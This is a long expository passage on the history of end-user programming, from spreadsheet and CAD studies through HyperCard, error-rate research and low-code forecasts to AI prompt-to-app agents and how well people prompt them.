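She considered letting people tell the computer what they wanted in ordinary conversation. If that became possible, she wrote, "the entire problem of end user programming would vanish". She didn't expect it to become possible, because conversation depends on surroundings and knowledge that the speakers share. "That's a nice one" might refer to a fresh lettuce in a grocery shop or a gruesome costume at a Halloween party. Language models can now hold a conversation, which she thought computers could not do. Her point about context is harder to dismiss, since a model can't account for the margins of the shop's printer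 unless someone or something supplies them.

### The colleague who knows more

Nardi and Miller had expected to study people working alone, but spouses and co-workers kept joining the interviews because they had helped build the spreadsheets being discussed. Nearly all the spreadsheets in the workplaces Nardi and Miller studied were joint efforts.

Betty, the chief financial officer of an eight-person company, had no technical background but built her own spreadsheets, including the layout and colours. Her husband Buzz, a professional programmer, added charts and the more difficult formulas. He could see what she needed from the sheet, so she never had to write a specification. Betty kept doing most of the work even with his help, whereas most people at APEX had stopped writing code once skilled colleagues were available.

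Nardi found a group between users like Betty and programmers like Buzz. These "local developers" were accountants or engineers who happened to like computers and read the manuals. Jennifer, who avoided manuals, asked for help from a man in her department who she thought stayed late at night to play with spreadsheets. People still learn this way. *The Paradox of Spreadsheet Self-Efficacy* (Xia, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 100 spreadsheet users in administrative and finance jobs, describes informal sharing as vital to how end-user programmers gain expertise.

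Nardi's second study, with Michelle Gantt, is closer to design tools. They interviewed 24 CAD users in seven companies, including architects, engineers and industrial designers. Three of the companies had given local developers official time and resources, and one company called them "gardeners". Gardeners wrote small programs to automate drawing tasks, and they tested useful programs written by colleagues and shared them with the group. The most advanced wrote in general languages such as C or in AutoLISP, an extension language for CAD. These users were making parts of their own design tools, but they were trained professionals extending a commercial product that already did most of what they needed.

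### HyperCard and Visual Basic

A spreadsheet gave its author a grid whether or not she wanted one. Two products let people build other kinds of screens.

Apple began including HyperCard free with new Macintosh computers in 1987. Users drew "cards", placed buttons and text fields on them, and linked them into a stack. To make a button show the next card, they attached a three-line script whose middle line read "go to next card". Teachers made lessons and quizzes, and hobbyists made catalogues, address books and games. The most famous HyperCard product was the original Macintosh version of Myst, a best-selling 1993 adventure game, but its makers ran a game studio and produced the pictures with other software.

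Microsoft's Visual Basic followed in 1991. The user dragged buttons and boxes onto an empty window, then wrote the code that ran when someone clicked them. Office staff used it for order forms and small databases, and professional programmers adopted it in large numbers. Microsoft later built a version, Visual Basic for Applications, into Excel. In SERP's *Survey on Spreadsheet Usage* (2006), 99 percent of 1,597 respondents used Excel in their jobs and 25 percent used Visual Basic for Applications. These figures suggest that far fewer people wrote code than formulas. The gap may be even wider, because some of the 25 percent may only have run programs that colleagues wrote.

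Researchers learned much less about the people who used these tools. In 1993 Nardi listed HyperCard as one of the systems whose users she would like to know more about. Both products made it easy to put a button on a screen but offered little help in deciding where it should go. A confusing screen is also harder to detect than a wrong total, which a bookkeeper can check with a calculator, because the screen's maker has to watch other people use it to see the problem.

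### Boehm's 55 million

The best-known forecast of the period came from a project on estimating software costs. In *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes*, Boehm, Clark and colleagues (1995) forecast who would be developing software in 2005, to decide which kinds of work their new model should cover. They expected 55 million end-user programmers and only 2.75 million software professionals. They built no cost model for the end-user programmers, whose applications typically took only hours or days to develop.

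According to a footnote, the team calculated the number by taking government projections of how many Americans would work in each occupation in 2005 and multiplying each by the share they assumed would be end-user programmers. For example, they assumed 10 percent of 25 million service workers, or 2.5 million, and 40 percent of 17 million people in marketing and sales, or 6.8 million. They used their own judgement to extrapolate these shares from 1989 census data on computer use in each occupation.

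Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers (2005) criticised the undocumented adjustments in this method and made new estimates from fresh labour statistics. In *AHA! Strategies for Gaining Insights into Software Design*, Shaw (2024) recalls that the resulting figure for 2005 was 80 million people using computers at work. In *Experience Factors and Tool Use in End-User Web Development*, Kase (2009) reports a 2006 estimate of 50 million workers who used spreadsheets or databases. The nearest figure for people who would call themselves programmers is 13 million, which *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited* projected for 2012.

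| Who counts as an end-user programmer | Estimated number | The forecast of 55 million was |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who used a computer at work | 80 million (2005) | 31% too low |
| Anyone who used a spreadsheet or database at work | 50 million (2006) | 10% too high |
| Anyone who would say they program | 13 million (2012) | About four times too high |

The second definition is probably closest to what Boehm's team had in mind, because their examples of tools for this group begin with spreadsheets and query systems. By that definition the forecast was very good, but partly by luck, because the team underestimated how many people would use computers and counted too many of those users as programmers, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. The second definition also includes clerks who type figures into a spreadsheet that someone else built. A count of people who wrote formulas would be below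 50 million.

Other groups are missing from that row. *End User Software Engineering* mentions millions more who designed websites with JavaScript, wrote simulations or prototyped interfaces in Flash, an animation program. *Spreadsheet Engineering* (2007) points to a problem that no survey can fully solve. If an end-user programmer is someone who writes a program for her own use, an accountant counts as one when she builds a spreadsheet for herself but not when she builds one for her boss.

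Boehm and colleagues also forecast that users would develop most information-processing applications themselves. If every spreadsheet counts as an application, they were almost certainly right. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, cites a census of the department servers at just two organisations that found 65,806 spreadsheets, averaging over 4,000 formulas each. The answer could easily be different if applications were measured by hours of use or money spent.

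### How often spreadsheets are wrong

If the sales manager adds the East in a new row just below the West, her formula may still sum only the first three regions, depending on the program. The total will still look reasonable.

Raymond Panko, a business professor at the University of Hawaii, spent decades collecting evidence about such mistakes. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, brings together audits of spreadsheets in real use and laboratory experiments. The share with errors depends heavily on what the auditors counted:

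| Evidence | Spreadsheets | With errors | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, tax audit, 1992 | 273 | 11% | Errors that led to more tax |
| Coopers & Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | 91% | Spreadsheets off by at least 5% |
| KPMG, 1997 | 22 | 91% | "Major errors" |
| All seven audits to 2000 | 367 | 24% | Varied |
| Laboratory experiments | 1,170 | 51% | Mostly any departure from a known answer |

The 24 percent figure mainly reflects the tax audit, which supplied three-quarters of the spreadsheets. Panko gives more weight to later audits, which used better methods. His 2016 review covers 85 inspections, most of which took several days per spreadsheet, and they found errors in 94 percent of the spreadsheets. Commercial auditing firms carried out most of these inspections. Companies presumably pay for days of checking only when a model is large or important, so the 94 percent shouldn't be applied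 to every household budget.

In laboratory studies, participants built a spreadsheet from a written problem with a known solution, such as the cost of building two walls, so researchers could find every mistake. Most of the spreadsheets had only 25 to 50 cells, yet half were wrong. Across 14 such studies, in which 967 people worked alone, an average of 3.9 percent of cells contained an error. Panko's measure counts a mistake only in the cell where it starts, not in other cells that are wrong because of it.

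At first, professional programmers make errors about as often as spreadsheet authors. Four large collections of industrial data show errors in 1.9 to 3.7 percent of lines of code. But software teams spend around a third of their effort on formal testing, which spreadsheet authors rarely do.

Experience seems to reduce spreadsheet errors less than one might hope. On the wall problem, 35 percent of undergraduates' spreadsheets had errors, compared with 24 percent for business students with at least 250 hours of practice. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experienced group had only 17 people, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Working together may help more. In one experiment, 86 percent of people working alone produced a spreadsheet with an error, compared with 27 percent of groups of three. However, there were only 15 groups, and an earlier experiment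 found almost no benefit from working in pairs. If the benefit is real, the helpful colleagues Nardi described may have prevented errors as well as added charts.

Spreadsheet developers are poor judges of their own work. In another experiment, the median developer estimated a 10 percent chance of having made a mistake, but 86 percent had made one. When Panko asked the class who thought they were among the 14 percent who had made no mistakes, well over half raised their hands. Inspection by eye also misses many errors. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, inspectors found 60 percent of the errors on average. Omissions are especially hard to spot, because the inspector has to notice something that isn't there.

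### How small error rates add up

An error rate of 1 percent per cell sounds harmless. Let *p* be the chance that any one cell is wrong. The chance that it is right is 1 − *p*. If the cells are independent, the chance that all *n* of them are right is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. In every other case there is at least one error, so:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

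If each of 100 cells has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that every cell is right is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The chance of at least one error is about 63 percent.

| Error rate per cell | 25 cells | 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% |

The formula fits the experiments fairly well. At an error rate of 2 percent per cell, it predicts errors in 40 percent of spreadsheets with 25 cells and 64 percent of those with 50. In the experiments, 51 percent of spreadsheets overall had errors. Keeping a large spreadsheet free of errors requires far more accuracy than people achieve. In one survey of 72 end-user developers, the average spreadsheet had 6,000 cells. Even at an error rate of one in ten thousand cells, 45 percent of spreadsheets that size would contain a mistake.

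But errors in real cells are not independent. People write a formula once and copy it, so one mistake can spread to many cells. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) cites an audit of 50 working spreadsheets in which each error affected about ten cells on average. If 100 cells are copies of only ten formulas, *n* should be 10, and at a 1 percent error rate the risk of at least one error falls from 63 to about 10 percent. Errors also cluster by author. Suppose half of all authors never make a mistake and the other half get 2 percent of cells wrong. The average error rate is still 1 percent, but only 43 percent of all 100-cell spreadsheets will contain an error.

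### Whether the errors matter

Businesses have relied on these spreadsheets for decades without collapsing, which suggests that many of the errors do little harm. Panko partly agrees. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) repeats his and Halverson's suspicion that quite a few errors are too small to matter or still lead to the right decision, and estimates that only about 5 percent of spreadsheets have "show stopper" errors. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), that figure comes from interviews with only two senior spreadsheet auditors, who independently gave similar estimates.

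*Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008) provides more direct evidence from an audit of spreadsheets in actual use. The researchers asked the developers to verify each error, then calculated how much fixing it changed the results. Many errors had no effect on the numbers, and others affected only unimportant parts of the spreadsheet, but some changed key results substantially.

The reply is therefore right about many individual errors but weaker as a defence of whole spreadsheets. The Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG audits excluded small errors and still found serious ones in 91 percent of the models they examined. The stakes can also be high. In a survey that asked 256 developers to describe one of their spreadsheets, 42 percent said its highest-ranking user was their chief executive.

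Some errors do no harm until another person opens the file. A user who doesn't realise that a cell contains a formula may type a number over it. The result is correct that day, but the cell no longer updates, so the next user gets a wrong answer. A survey of spreadsheets at an Australian mining company found this mistake in about 30 percent of them. Locking the formula cells prevents it, but in the surveys that Panko cites, spreadsheet authors had locked them in at most half of their spreadsheets.

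## 2005 to 2025: citizen developers, low-code and the analysts' percentages

In a web application, colleagues can't overwrite a formula by accident, because they see only a form to fill in. But in the mid-2000s, building a web application usually took a programmer. Several companies then tried to let non-programmers build their own, as VisiCalc had let them do with budgets.

Their early attempts included mashup tools, which combined data from different websites. The best known was Yahoo Pipes, launched in 2007. Its users dragged boxes onto a page and joined them with lines. The owner of the hardware shop could have connected three boxes that fetched her suppliers' news feeds to a fourth that kept only the items mentioning hinges. Yahoo ran the result on its own servers for free.

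Microsoft and Google closed their mashup tools, Popfly and Mashup Editor, in 2009, and Yahoo closed Pipes in 2015, saying it wanted to concentrate on its main products. Free tools earned little directly, and mashups depended on other websites, whose owners could withdraw a feed or block outside requests. When Pipes shut down, everything people had built on it stopped running, whereas a spreadsheet stays on its owner's computer.

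### Building a leave-request application

Low-code platforms, a name the research firm Forrester popularised in 2014, attracted paying customers. People assemble an application from visual parts and write little code, or none on a no-code platform. For example, an office manager at a 60-person company who has never programmed might build an application to replace the emails staff send to request leave. Analysts would call this manager a citizen developer, which usually means an employee outside the IT department who builds applications that others also use.

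She starts with the data model, which describes the tables and how they relate. One table lists the employees, with each person's manager and remaining days of leave. The other lists the requests, each with an employee, a first day, a last day and a status. She links the two so that the platform can find the manager for each request.

The platform generates screens from these tables. Employees get a form with two date pickers, and managers get a list of pending requests. She can drag the fields around, rename them and hide the ones that staff shouldn't fill in.

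Next come the workflow rules, which many platforms display as a chain of boxes. In words, hers go like this:

```
WHEN someone submits a request:
    COUNT the days from the first day to the last
    IF the count is more than the days remaining:
        SET status to "refused" and EMAIL the employee
    OTHERWISE:
        EMAIL the manager with two buttons, Approve and Decline
WHEN the manager approves:
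    SET status to "approved"
    SUBTRACT the count from the days remaining
    ADD the absence to the team calendar
```

The email and calendar steps use connectors, which are ready-made links to other software. She signs in to the calendar once and picks "create event" from a menu. Then she clicks "publish" and sends her colleagues a link. The platform hosts the application, so she doesn't need a server.

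The first Christmas exposes a mistake in the rule. Priya has six days of leave left and asks for Thursday 24 December to Monday 4 January. The rule counts 12 days and rejects her request. Leaving out weekends reduces the count to eight, which is still too many. The correct count is five, because three of those eight days are English public holidays. Once the office manager understands the cause, she can fix it herself with a table of holidays.

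### Where she needs a professional

Other faults are harder to see. If someone with six days of leave left submits two five-day requests before the manager has opened either, both pass the check. If the manager then approves both, the balance drops to minus four. A professional would probably test for this, having seen it in other systems. A professional would also know that hiding the "reason for absence" field on a screen may not stop colleagues from reading it in the underlying table. If the company's payroll system has no connector, somebody has to write one.

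Gartner (2021), the research firm behind most of this period's forecasts, warned in February of that year that many complex configuration tasks require specialist skills even though they involve no code. Applications built by staff also need professional support. Microsoft, which sells the low-code product Power Apps, describes administrators who set access rules, monitor usage and manage testing and updates.

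Custom screens cause particular trouble. *An Empirical Study of Developer Discussions on Low-Code Software Development Challenges* (2021) analysed about 5,000 posts about nine popular platforms on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. More than 40 percent of the questions were about customising interfaces or services, and 75.9 percent of those had no accepted answer. Some askers may have solved the problem without marking an answer, so the second figure probably overstates how many got stuck.

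This matters for design tools, which are mostly custom interface. The shop owner could easily store her products and prices on a low-code platform, but forms and lists are much less suited to dragging a price across a label or printing 24 labels to the millimetre. In *Magic Quadrant for Enterprise Low-Code Application Platforms*, a Gartner comparison of vendors, Matvitskyy and Davis (2024) advise companies to use prebuilt interface components where possible instead of custom, "pixel perfect" ones. That is sensible for leave requests, but it rules out much of what a drawing editor does.

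These platforms also make users dependent on the vendor, as Yahoo Pipes did. *Application Development Research Predicts Low-Code Tooling Takeover* (Ramel, 2019) quotes Gartner's 2019 definition of the platforms, in which Gartner acknowledges that they improve productivity but reduce portability between vendors. If the office manager's platform closes or doubles its price, she will probably have to rebuild the application elsewhere.

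### A quarter of new business applications by 2014

Tom Davenport, a professor of IT and management at Babson College, called forecasting low-code "a fool's errand" because people define it differently. Rabinowitz (2021) quotes him in *Low code by the numbers*, published on the website of ServiceNow, which sells low-code software. Gartner's forecasts support his view.

Gartner made the first of these forecasts at its conference in Orlando on 22 October 2009, predicting that citizen developers would build at least 25 percent of new business applications by 2014. Taft (2009) reported in *Gartner*, an article for the trade magazine eWeek, that the firm defined a citizen developer as a user outside the scope of corporate IT and its governance who creates applications for others. Eric Knipp, the analyst who presented the idea, named mashup tools as one thing that would help.

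Gartner (2011) repeated the forecast with the same number and date, but changed the definition of a citizen developer to require tools that corporate IT had sanctioned. An accountant who built an expenses database for her department with unsanctioned tools would have met the earlier definition but not this one. Gartner's later glossary entry, *Citizen Developer*, requires only that nobody has actively forbidden the tools, and includes people who build just for themselves.

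"New business application" was just as loosely defined. Knipp compared citizen developers' work to what people already made in Excel and Access, Microsoft's database program. If those files count, the forecast was probably true before he made it, because office staff had already built so many spreadsheets. If only applications on approved platforms count, checking the forecast would require a breakdown of 2014's new applications by who built them, and nobody seems to have published one. The forecast has a date and a percentage but no agreed denominator or data source, so it can't be scored.

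### 65 percent of development activity by 2024

According to Ramel, Gartner predicted in August 2019 that low-code would account for more than 65 percent of application development activity by 2024. "Activity" might mean hours, money or finished applications. The forecast also does not cover who does the work.

Gartner itself provides the best evidence on the outcome. According to Matvitskyy and Davis, 10 percent of software development organisations used an enterprise low-code platform as their main internal developer platform in 2024. Suppose all organisations do the same amount of development, and that these 10 percent did all of theirs in low-code. The others would still have had to do about 61 percent of their development in low-code for the total to reach 65 percent, which is hard to believe when their main platform was something else.

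The forecast was very probably wrong, but this conclusion is provisional because the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The 10 percent leaves out simpler tools and may miss work done in business departments. *Gartner called it*, a 2026 blog post by the vendor Ninox, nevertheless presents the forecast as an established fact about a different quantity, stating that 65 percent of all *companies* were building with low-code by 2024.

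### 80 percent of technology products by 2024

Gartner (2021) went further in June, predicting that people who were not technology professionals would build 80 percent of technology products and services by 2024. VentureBeat's *80% of tech could be built outside IT by 2024 thanks to* reports that when the analyst Rajesh Kandaswamy was asked which ones he meant, he answered "all of them".

Gartner defined technology professionals as people whose main job is to help build technology products and services using specific technical skills. The builders it placed outside this group included citizen developers, data scientists and AI systems that generate software. Work by a data scientist who writes code all day could therefore count toward the forecast, and perhaps so could a professional programmer's work if an AI system wrote the code.

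Kandaswamy's example shows how little could count as a "service". Nicastro reports in *Will Citizen Engineers Build Most Technology Products and Services by 2024?* that Kandaswamy cited an actor who set up a Twitter account listing available vaccines when the pandemic closed his Broadway shows. Kandaswamy granted that the actor had created no product but counted the account as a useful service.

Vladimir Mikhalko, chief technology officer of the software company Influ2, thought the forecast was unrealistic because most people lack the expertise to create complex products. Suneet Dua of PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, thought it was realistic. PwC had trained its staff as citizen developers, and they had built more than 7,000 automations, visualisations and bots, which colleagues had downloaded over 5 million times.

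Both can be right, since PwC's staff had certainly made many useful things and Mikhalko was talking about software that a company could sell. The 80 percent forecast may have been too low even in 2021 if every Twitter account and small automation counts as one item, but it looks far too high if items are weighted by money or hours of use. The forecast can't be scored because no census of "all technology products and services" exists.

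### 70 percent of new applications by 2025

The most repeated percentage dates from November 2021, when Gartner (2021) predicted that 70 percent of new applications developed by organisations would use low-code or no-code technologies by 2025, up from less than 25 percent in 2020. This forecast is better than the others in that it gives a baseline.

Gartner's 70 percent forecast is weak because the word "use" is vague. If a bank's programmers write an application in Java and add a low-code workflow for approvals, the application may count. An IT department that did this in seven of its ten new projects could meet the target without any citizen developers. But readers could easily take the 70 percent as a forecast about the teams who use applications, because Gartner placed it beside a prediction that those teams would also assemble them.

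The wording of these forecasts matters a great deal. According to Rabinowitz, Forrester forecast that 75 percent of enterprise software development would use low-code platforms by the end of 2021. Gartner's figure for new applications a year earlier was below 25 percent. The two firms were presumably counting different things.

Gartner has published no matching count for 2025. The forecast of 70 percent is possible if any low-code component is enough, but the figure of 10 percent of development organisations in 2024 makes it doubtful if the application has to be built mainly on a low-code platform. Because the answer depends on the reading, the forecast can't be scored as it stands.

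### Four citizen developers for every professional

The last of Gartner's forecasts is that citizen developers will outnumber professional coders by four to one, but sources give different dates for it. Techzine's *Citizen developers to outnumber professionals coders by 4 to 1* reports it from Gartner's IT Symposium with a deadline of 2023. Quickbase's *Gartner® Report*, a vendor's page, quotes fuller wording from a Gartner report on the future of work, which limits the claim to "active citizen developers at large enterprises". Tech Newsday's *Citizen Developers will Surpass Professional Programmers by 2023* (2022) presented the forecast as new months before it fell due. By March 2026, Kissflow's *What Gartner Says About the Rise of the Citizen Developer*, another vendor's page, gave 2026 as the date for the same ratio.

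If the forecast was for 2023, whether it came true depends on who counts as a citizen developer. Techzine describes a citizen developer as anyone outside the IT department who develops scripts, functions or whole applications. In February 2021, Gartner estimated that 41 percent of employees outside IT customised or built data or technology solutions. In a hypothetical company with 10,000 such employees and 500 professional developers, that would be 4,100 people, more than eight for every professional. On this loose count, the forecast had come true two years early.

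A narrower count gives almost the opposite result. FutureCIO's *IDC* reports an undated estimate by the market research firm IDC of 1.76 million low-code developers, or 7.5 percent of all developers worldwide, which implies a total of about 23.5 million. Low-code developers would have had to increase about fiftyfold to outnumber the rest four to one. The estimate can't refute Gartner's forecast, because it leaves out people who work only in spreadsheets and isn't limited to large enterprises. It does show that "citizen developer" is too loosely defined to support a ratio.

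### 500 million new applications

In October 2018 IDC predicted that 500 million new "logical apps" would appear between 2018 and 2023, as many as in the previous 40 years. Its reasons included new tools, more developers, faster working methods and heavy reuse of code. IDC also expected low-code and no-code tools to enlarge the developer population by 30 percent by 2024, but it called the newcomers "a new class of professional developers".

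Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, used the number to make a different argument. CRN's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's 6 Key Statements At Inspire 2019* (2019) records him telling the company's business partners in July 2019 that 500 million apps would appear in the next five years, which moved the deadline to 2024. He said this was "more than" in the past 40 years, where IDC had said "equal to". He then argued that there would not be enough professional developers to build them all, "so we need citizen developers", and introduced Microsoft's low-code products as the answer.

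The number alone doesn't support that conclusion. Five hundred million apps in five years is about four per year for each of IDC's estimated 23.5 million developers. Whether that is a lot depends on how big a "logical app" is. IDC expected most software to consist of small, separate services, which could each be quick to build. Nadella expected no shortage of jobs for programmers, and in Quartz's *Microsoft shares plan to make anyone a software developer*, he predicted that companies would have more professional developers as well as citizen developers.

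The unit being counted also changed. chiefmartec (2020), a marketing technology blog, quotes IDC's predictions for 2020, which refer to over 500 million "digital apps and services" built with cloud-native methods by 2023. IDC's *1 Billion New Logical Applications* (2024) then doubled the figure and extended the forecast to 2028. The original forecast can't be scored unless IDC publishes a count for 2018 to 2023 and a rule for what counts as one app. Even a correct total would not show how many of the apps citizen developers built.

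### Professionals use low-code too

Sales of low-code products have grown, and Gartner (2022) expected them to reach $26.9 billion in 2023, up 19.6 percent in a year. Many of the customers are programmers, so this growth is weak evidence that end users are taking over, though people often read it that way. Forrester's *low-code platforms* page reports a survey from January 2024 in which 87 percent of enterprise developers used low-code for at least some of their work. That could be as little as an hour a month, so the figure shows how widely professionals have adopted these tools but gives little indication of how much they build with them.

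In InformationWeek's *Can AI Lead the Way in Low Code/No Code App Development?*, Gartner analyst Jason Wong describes how companies moved from experimenting with low-code to using it to rewrite parts of old systems. Matvitskyy and Jain (2025), in *Magic Quadrant for Enterprise Low-Code Application Platforms*, found the enterprise market "firmly oriented" towards professional developers, despite its earlier association with citizen development. They criticised the vendor Creatio for concentrating on citizen developers, because that didn't fully fit the market they were rating. Gartner has a separate category for citizen developers, which its *Citizen Application Development Platforms Reviews and Ratings* describes as tools for "simple, noncritical applications" such as forms and automated workflows.

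Headcounts are more favourable to end users. Thurrott's *Power Platform Now Has Over 7 Million Active Users* quotes Charles Lamanna of Microsoft saying that most of the people who used its low-code products each month were business users who didn't code. By 2025 he put the number of monthly users at 56 million (MSDynamicsWorld, 2025). That figure may include people who only run what a colleague made, like most of the "end users" at APEX in 1981. Those who build don't always work alone, either. Nicastro cites a low-code vendor's survey in which business users did only 6 percent of low-code development without IT involvement. A vendor's survey is weak evidence, but this result contradicts the usual sales pitch.

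Gartner (2021) found in a September survey that analytics was the most common type of work among employees who build tools outside IT, at 36 percent. Half of these employees built something for users beyond their own department, so many of their tools had to meet the higher standard required of shared tools.

### Forrester's case for citizen development

Forrester's argument relies less on a percentage. Its analysts had warned buyers that "hype haunts low-code platforms", but in August 2025 Forrester's *Velocity IS The ****ing Strategy* made a strong case for letting business staff build applications. A company may need to try hundreds or thousands of ideas to find out where AI is useful, and most of them will fail. The people who know the work are best placed to run those trials, because they can imagine a solution, judge the output and adjust it. A citizen developer told Forrester that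 getting an engineer to build his idea would have been like directing a film through the wrong end of a telescope.

Forrester gives three examples. A strategist at a global law firm built a database and workflow application that uses AI to help review private-equity contracts. A marketing manager at one of the ten largest American companies built an application that manages marketing content and uses a language model to write copy that outside agencies used to supply. A mechanic at a national railroad made a mobile app that analyses photographs of railcars for maintenance and safety problems and starts repair orders.

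These are more ambitious than a leave-request form, and all three builders knew their subject well. The argument is strongest for people like them and weaker for a non-designer who wants a design tool, since she may not be able to judge the layouts it produces. The examples are also successes that Forrester selected, so they can't show how often citizen developers fail.

In Forrester's 2025 survey, 89 percent of development executives said their firm was implementing or actively planning a citizen developer strategy. The figure combines firms that have started with firms that only plan to, and it counts strategies instead of working applications. The railroad example better shows how the work gets divided. After the mechanic showed that the idea worked, the company's data scientists took it over, refined it and extended it to video from the rail yards.

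## 2022 to 2026: how a prompt becomes an application, and who succeeds at it

Low-code platforms supplied ready-made parts, but the office manager still had to design the tables, arrange the screens and write the rules for leave requests herself. With prompt-to-app tools, she can describe the application in a paragraph, and a language model designs and builds it.

Early models could not do this, because they wrote code once and stopped. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,749 prompts that 80 students wrote in early 2023 for one of these models, OpenAI's code-davinci-002. In one exercise, students described a function that adds up a grocery bill. The model wrote a few lines of code from each description, and a test platform compared the results with known answers. Six eggs at 0.99, one milk at 1.49 and two loaves at 3.50 cost 14.43, and 7 percent tax brings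 the bill to 15.4401, but the expected answer was 15.44. One student's first description failed because it didn't mention rounding. The student added a sentence about decimal places, and the second passed.

The model never saw the failed test, so the student had to work out what was wrong. People who built larger programs with ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022, similarly had to copy the code into a file, run it and paste any error message back into the chat. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) dates the next change to early 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex began to plan a job, run the code and revise it with little help.

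### How the loop works

An agent combines a language model with an ordinary program, often called a harness. The harness sends the model the user's request, instructions from the tool's maker and a list of available actions, such as writing a file, running a command or opening a web page. The model outputs an action. The harness carries it out and returns the result, which may be an error message, and the model outputs the next action. This continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or the harness reaches a limit.

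Products differ in the details, but a run on the shop owner's request for a label tool might go like this:

1. The model interprets the request. "Print a full sheet" implies a grid of labels and a print button, though she mentioned neither.
2. It fills the gaps with defaults, such as a font and a currency sign.
3. It chooses a framework, which is ready-made code for the common parts of an application.
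4. It writes the files. One might hold the form for entering products and another the layout of the label.
5. It starts the program. If a file is missing, the program stops with an error message, and the model writes the file.
6. It opens the application in a browser, types "Brass hinge" and "3.20", clicks the button and checks that a label appears.
7. It repairs whatever failed and repeats the test.
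8. The tool copies the finished files to a server and gives her a web address, sometimes only after she clicks "publish".

A one-sentence prompt can set off more than a hundred actions. Suppose the label tool has 30 files and needs five setup commands, which makes 35 actions. Ten browser checks with four actions each (load the page, type, click, look at the result) add 40. If six checks fail, and each repair takes three actions plus a repeat of the four-action check, that adds 42, for a total of 117. An application with user accounts and a database can need several such rounds, which brings the total to hundreds of actions.

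The guide *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) distinguishes general chatbots and agents from integrated platforms, which handle the whole process. These platforms build both the front end, which users see, and the back end, which includes the server and database. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) compared four popular products by asking each to make a small password manager. Replit, Lovable and Bolt had a chat on the left and a live preview of the application on the right. Cursor, marketed as a code editor, had the code on the left and the chat on the right.

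The loop is good at finding faults that the agent can observe, such as a crash or a button that does nothing. It can't find a mismatch with the shop's printer, because the agent has no access to the printer. It can also miss a misunderstanding of the request. If the model takes "a full sheet" to mean 24 copies of one label, it will probably test for 24 copies and pass its own test.

### Decisions the model makes without asking

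The shop owner asked for "a tool for laying out price labels, where I enter the product and the price, pick a size and print a full sheet". A model has to decide many things she left open before it can write any code. The defaults in this table are invented, but each is a reasonable guess.

| What the request leaves open | A possible default | When the default fails |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a sheet holds one product or many | 24 copies of one label | She wants labels for 24 different products |
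| Paper size | US Letter | Her label sheets are A4 |
| What to do with long names | Cut them off at the edge | Two sizes of brass hinge get the same label |
| Where to keep the products | In her browser | Her assistant uses another computer |
| Who can open the tool | Anyone with the address | She adds what she paid her suppliers |

The paper size alone could ruin the result. A common A4 label sheet has eight rows, each 37 millimetres high, or 296 millimetres in all. US Letter paper is only 279 millimetres long, so only seven rows fit if the program assumes that size. Even with the right paper size, the browser may shrink the page slightly to fit the printer's margins. If it shrinks by 1 percent, the bottom edge of the last row moves up by three millimetres. The on-screen preview still looks right.

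A builder would ask some of these questions before starting, but an agent may have instructions not to. *VISTA* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents build web applications from pictures and descriptions. Its instructions tell the agent that no user is available and to choose the framework, styling and database "silently and proceed". These instructions were written for an automated test, so those in commercial products may differ. But any tool that gets only one prompt also has to proceed without answers from the user.

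Programmers overlook these decisions too. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes developers who hand design decisions to agents, often without realising it. It proposes a prototype that asks the programmer design questions and keeps a list of the answers. In a trial with 14 programmers, this helped keep them and the agent in agreement. Letting a model ask questions may not be enough, since *CONTRA* (2026) reports that models left to decide for themselves often fail to ask necessary ones. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports that agents may also leave out security requirements that the user did not mention, such as having the server check users' permissions.

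*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much missing information can reduce AI agents' success on software jobs. It adapted 100 jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, and gave agents an incomplete version of the client's request. A second AI model, which had the full requirements, played the client. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed all the tests on only 6 percent of jobs when it could not ask questions. That share rose to 49 percent when it questioned the client, and to 75 percent when it had the full requirements from the start.

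The model and the jobs were the same each time, so the rise from 6 to 75 percent came from the model having more information. But 6 percent is probably too pessimistic for a label tool, because the jobs were large and the tests required agreed input and output formats, which an agent could hardly guess and a human client might not have cared about. Li and colleagues also excluded design-oriented jobs that were hard to grade objectively, so the experiment can't show how well a model guesses what a good layout looks like.

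### What people leave out of prompts

Researchers noticed early on that non-experts have trouble giving models instructions. The best-known study is *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023) by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues. AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview with co-author Qian Yang, summarises it. In the study, ten people tried to build a tutorial chatbot by writing instructions for GPT-3 in ordinary language. Four were professional programmers, three were amateurs and three had little or no programming experience.

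The participants tried ideas as they occurred to them but made little systematic progress. They also wrote to the model as they would to a person. Repeating an instruction made GPT-3 more likely to follow it, but people were reluctant to do so even after the researchers told them this, because it felt impolite. Yang warns that a prompt can be brittle, working only for certain inputs, so someone who gets good answers to three questions may trust it too much. Ten people are too few to compare programmers with non-programmers. Newer models take less work to prompt, but a label tool that its maker has tried only with short product names may still be brittle.

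Lucchetti and colleagues tested two explanations for why beginners' prompts fail. The students, who had each completed one programming course, might lack the right vocabulary, or they might leave out information the model needed. To test the first explanation, the researchers replaced technical terms in the prompts with words students commonly used, and vice versa, then ran each version many times on two newer models. Correcting the terminology did not reliably improve the results. Some wrong words did make the results worse because they changed the meaning of the prompt, such as "print" where the function had to return a value.

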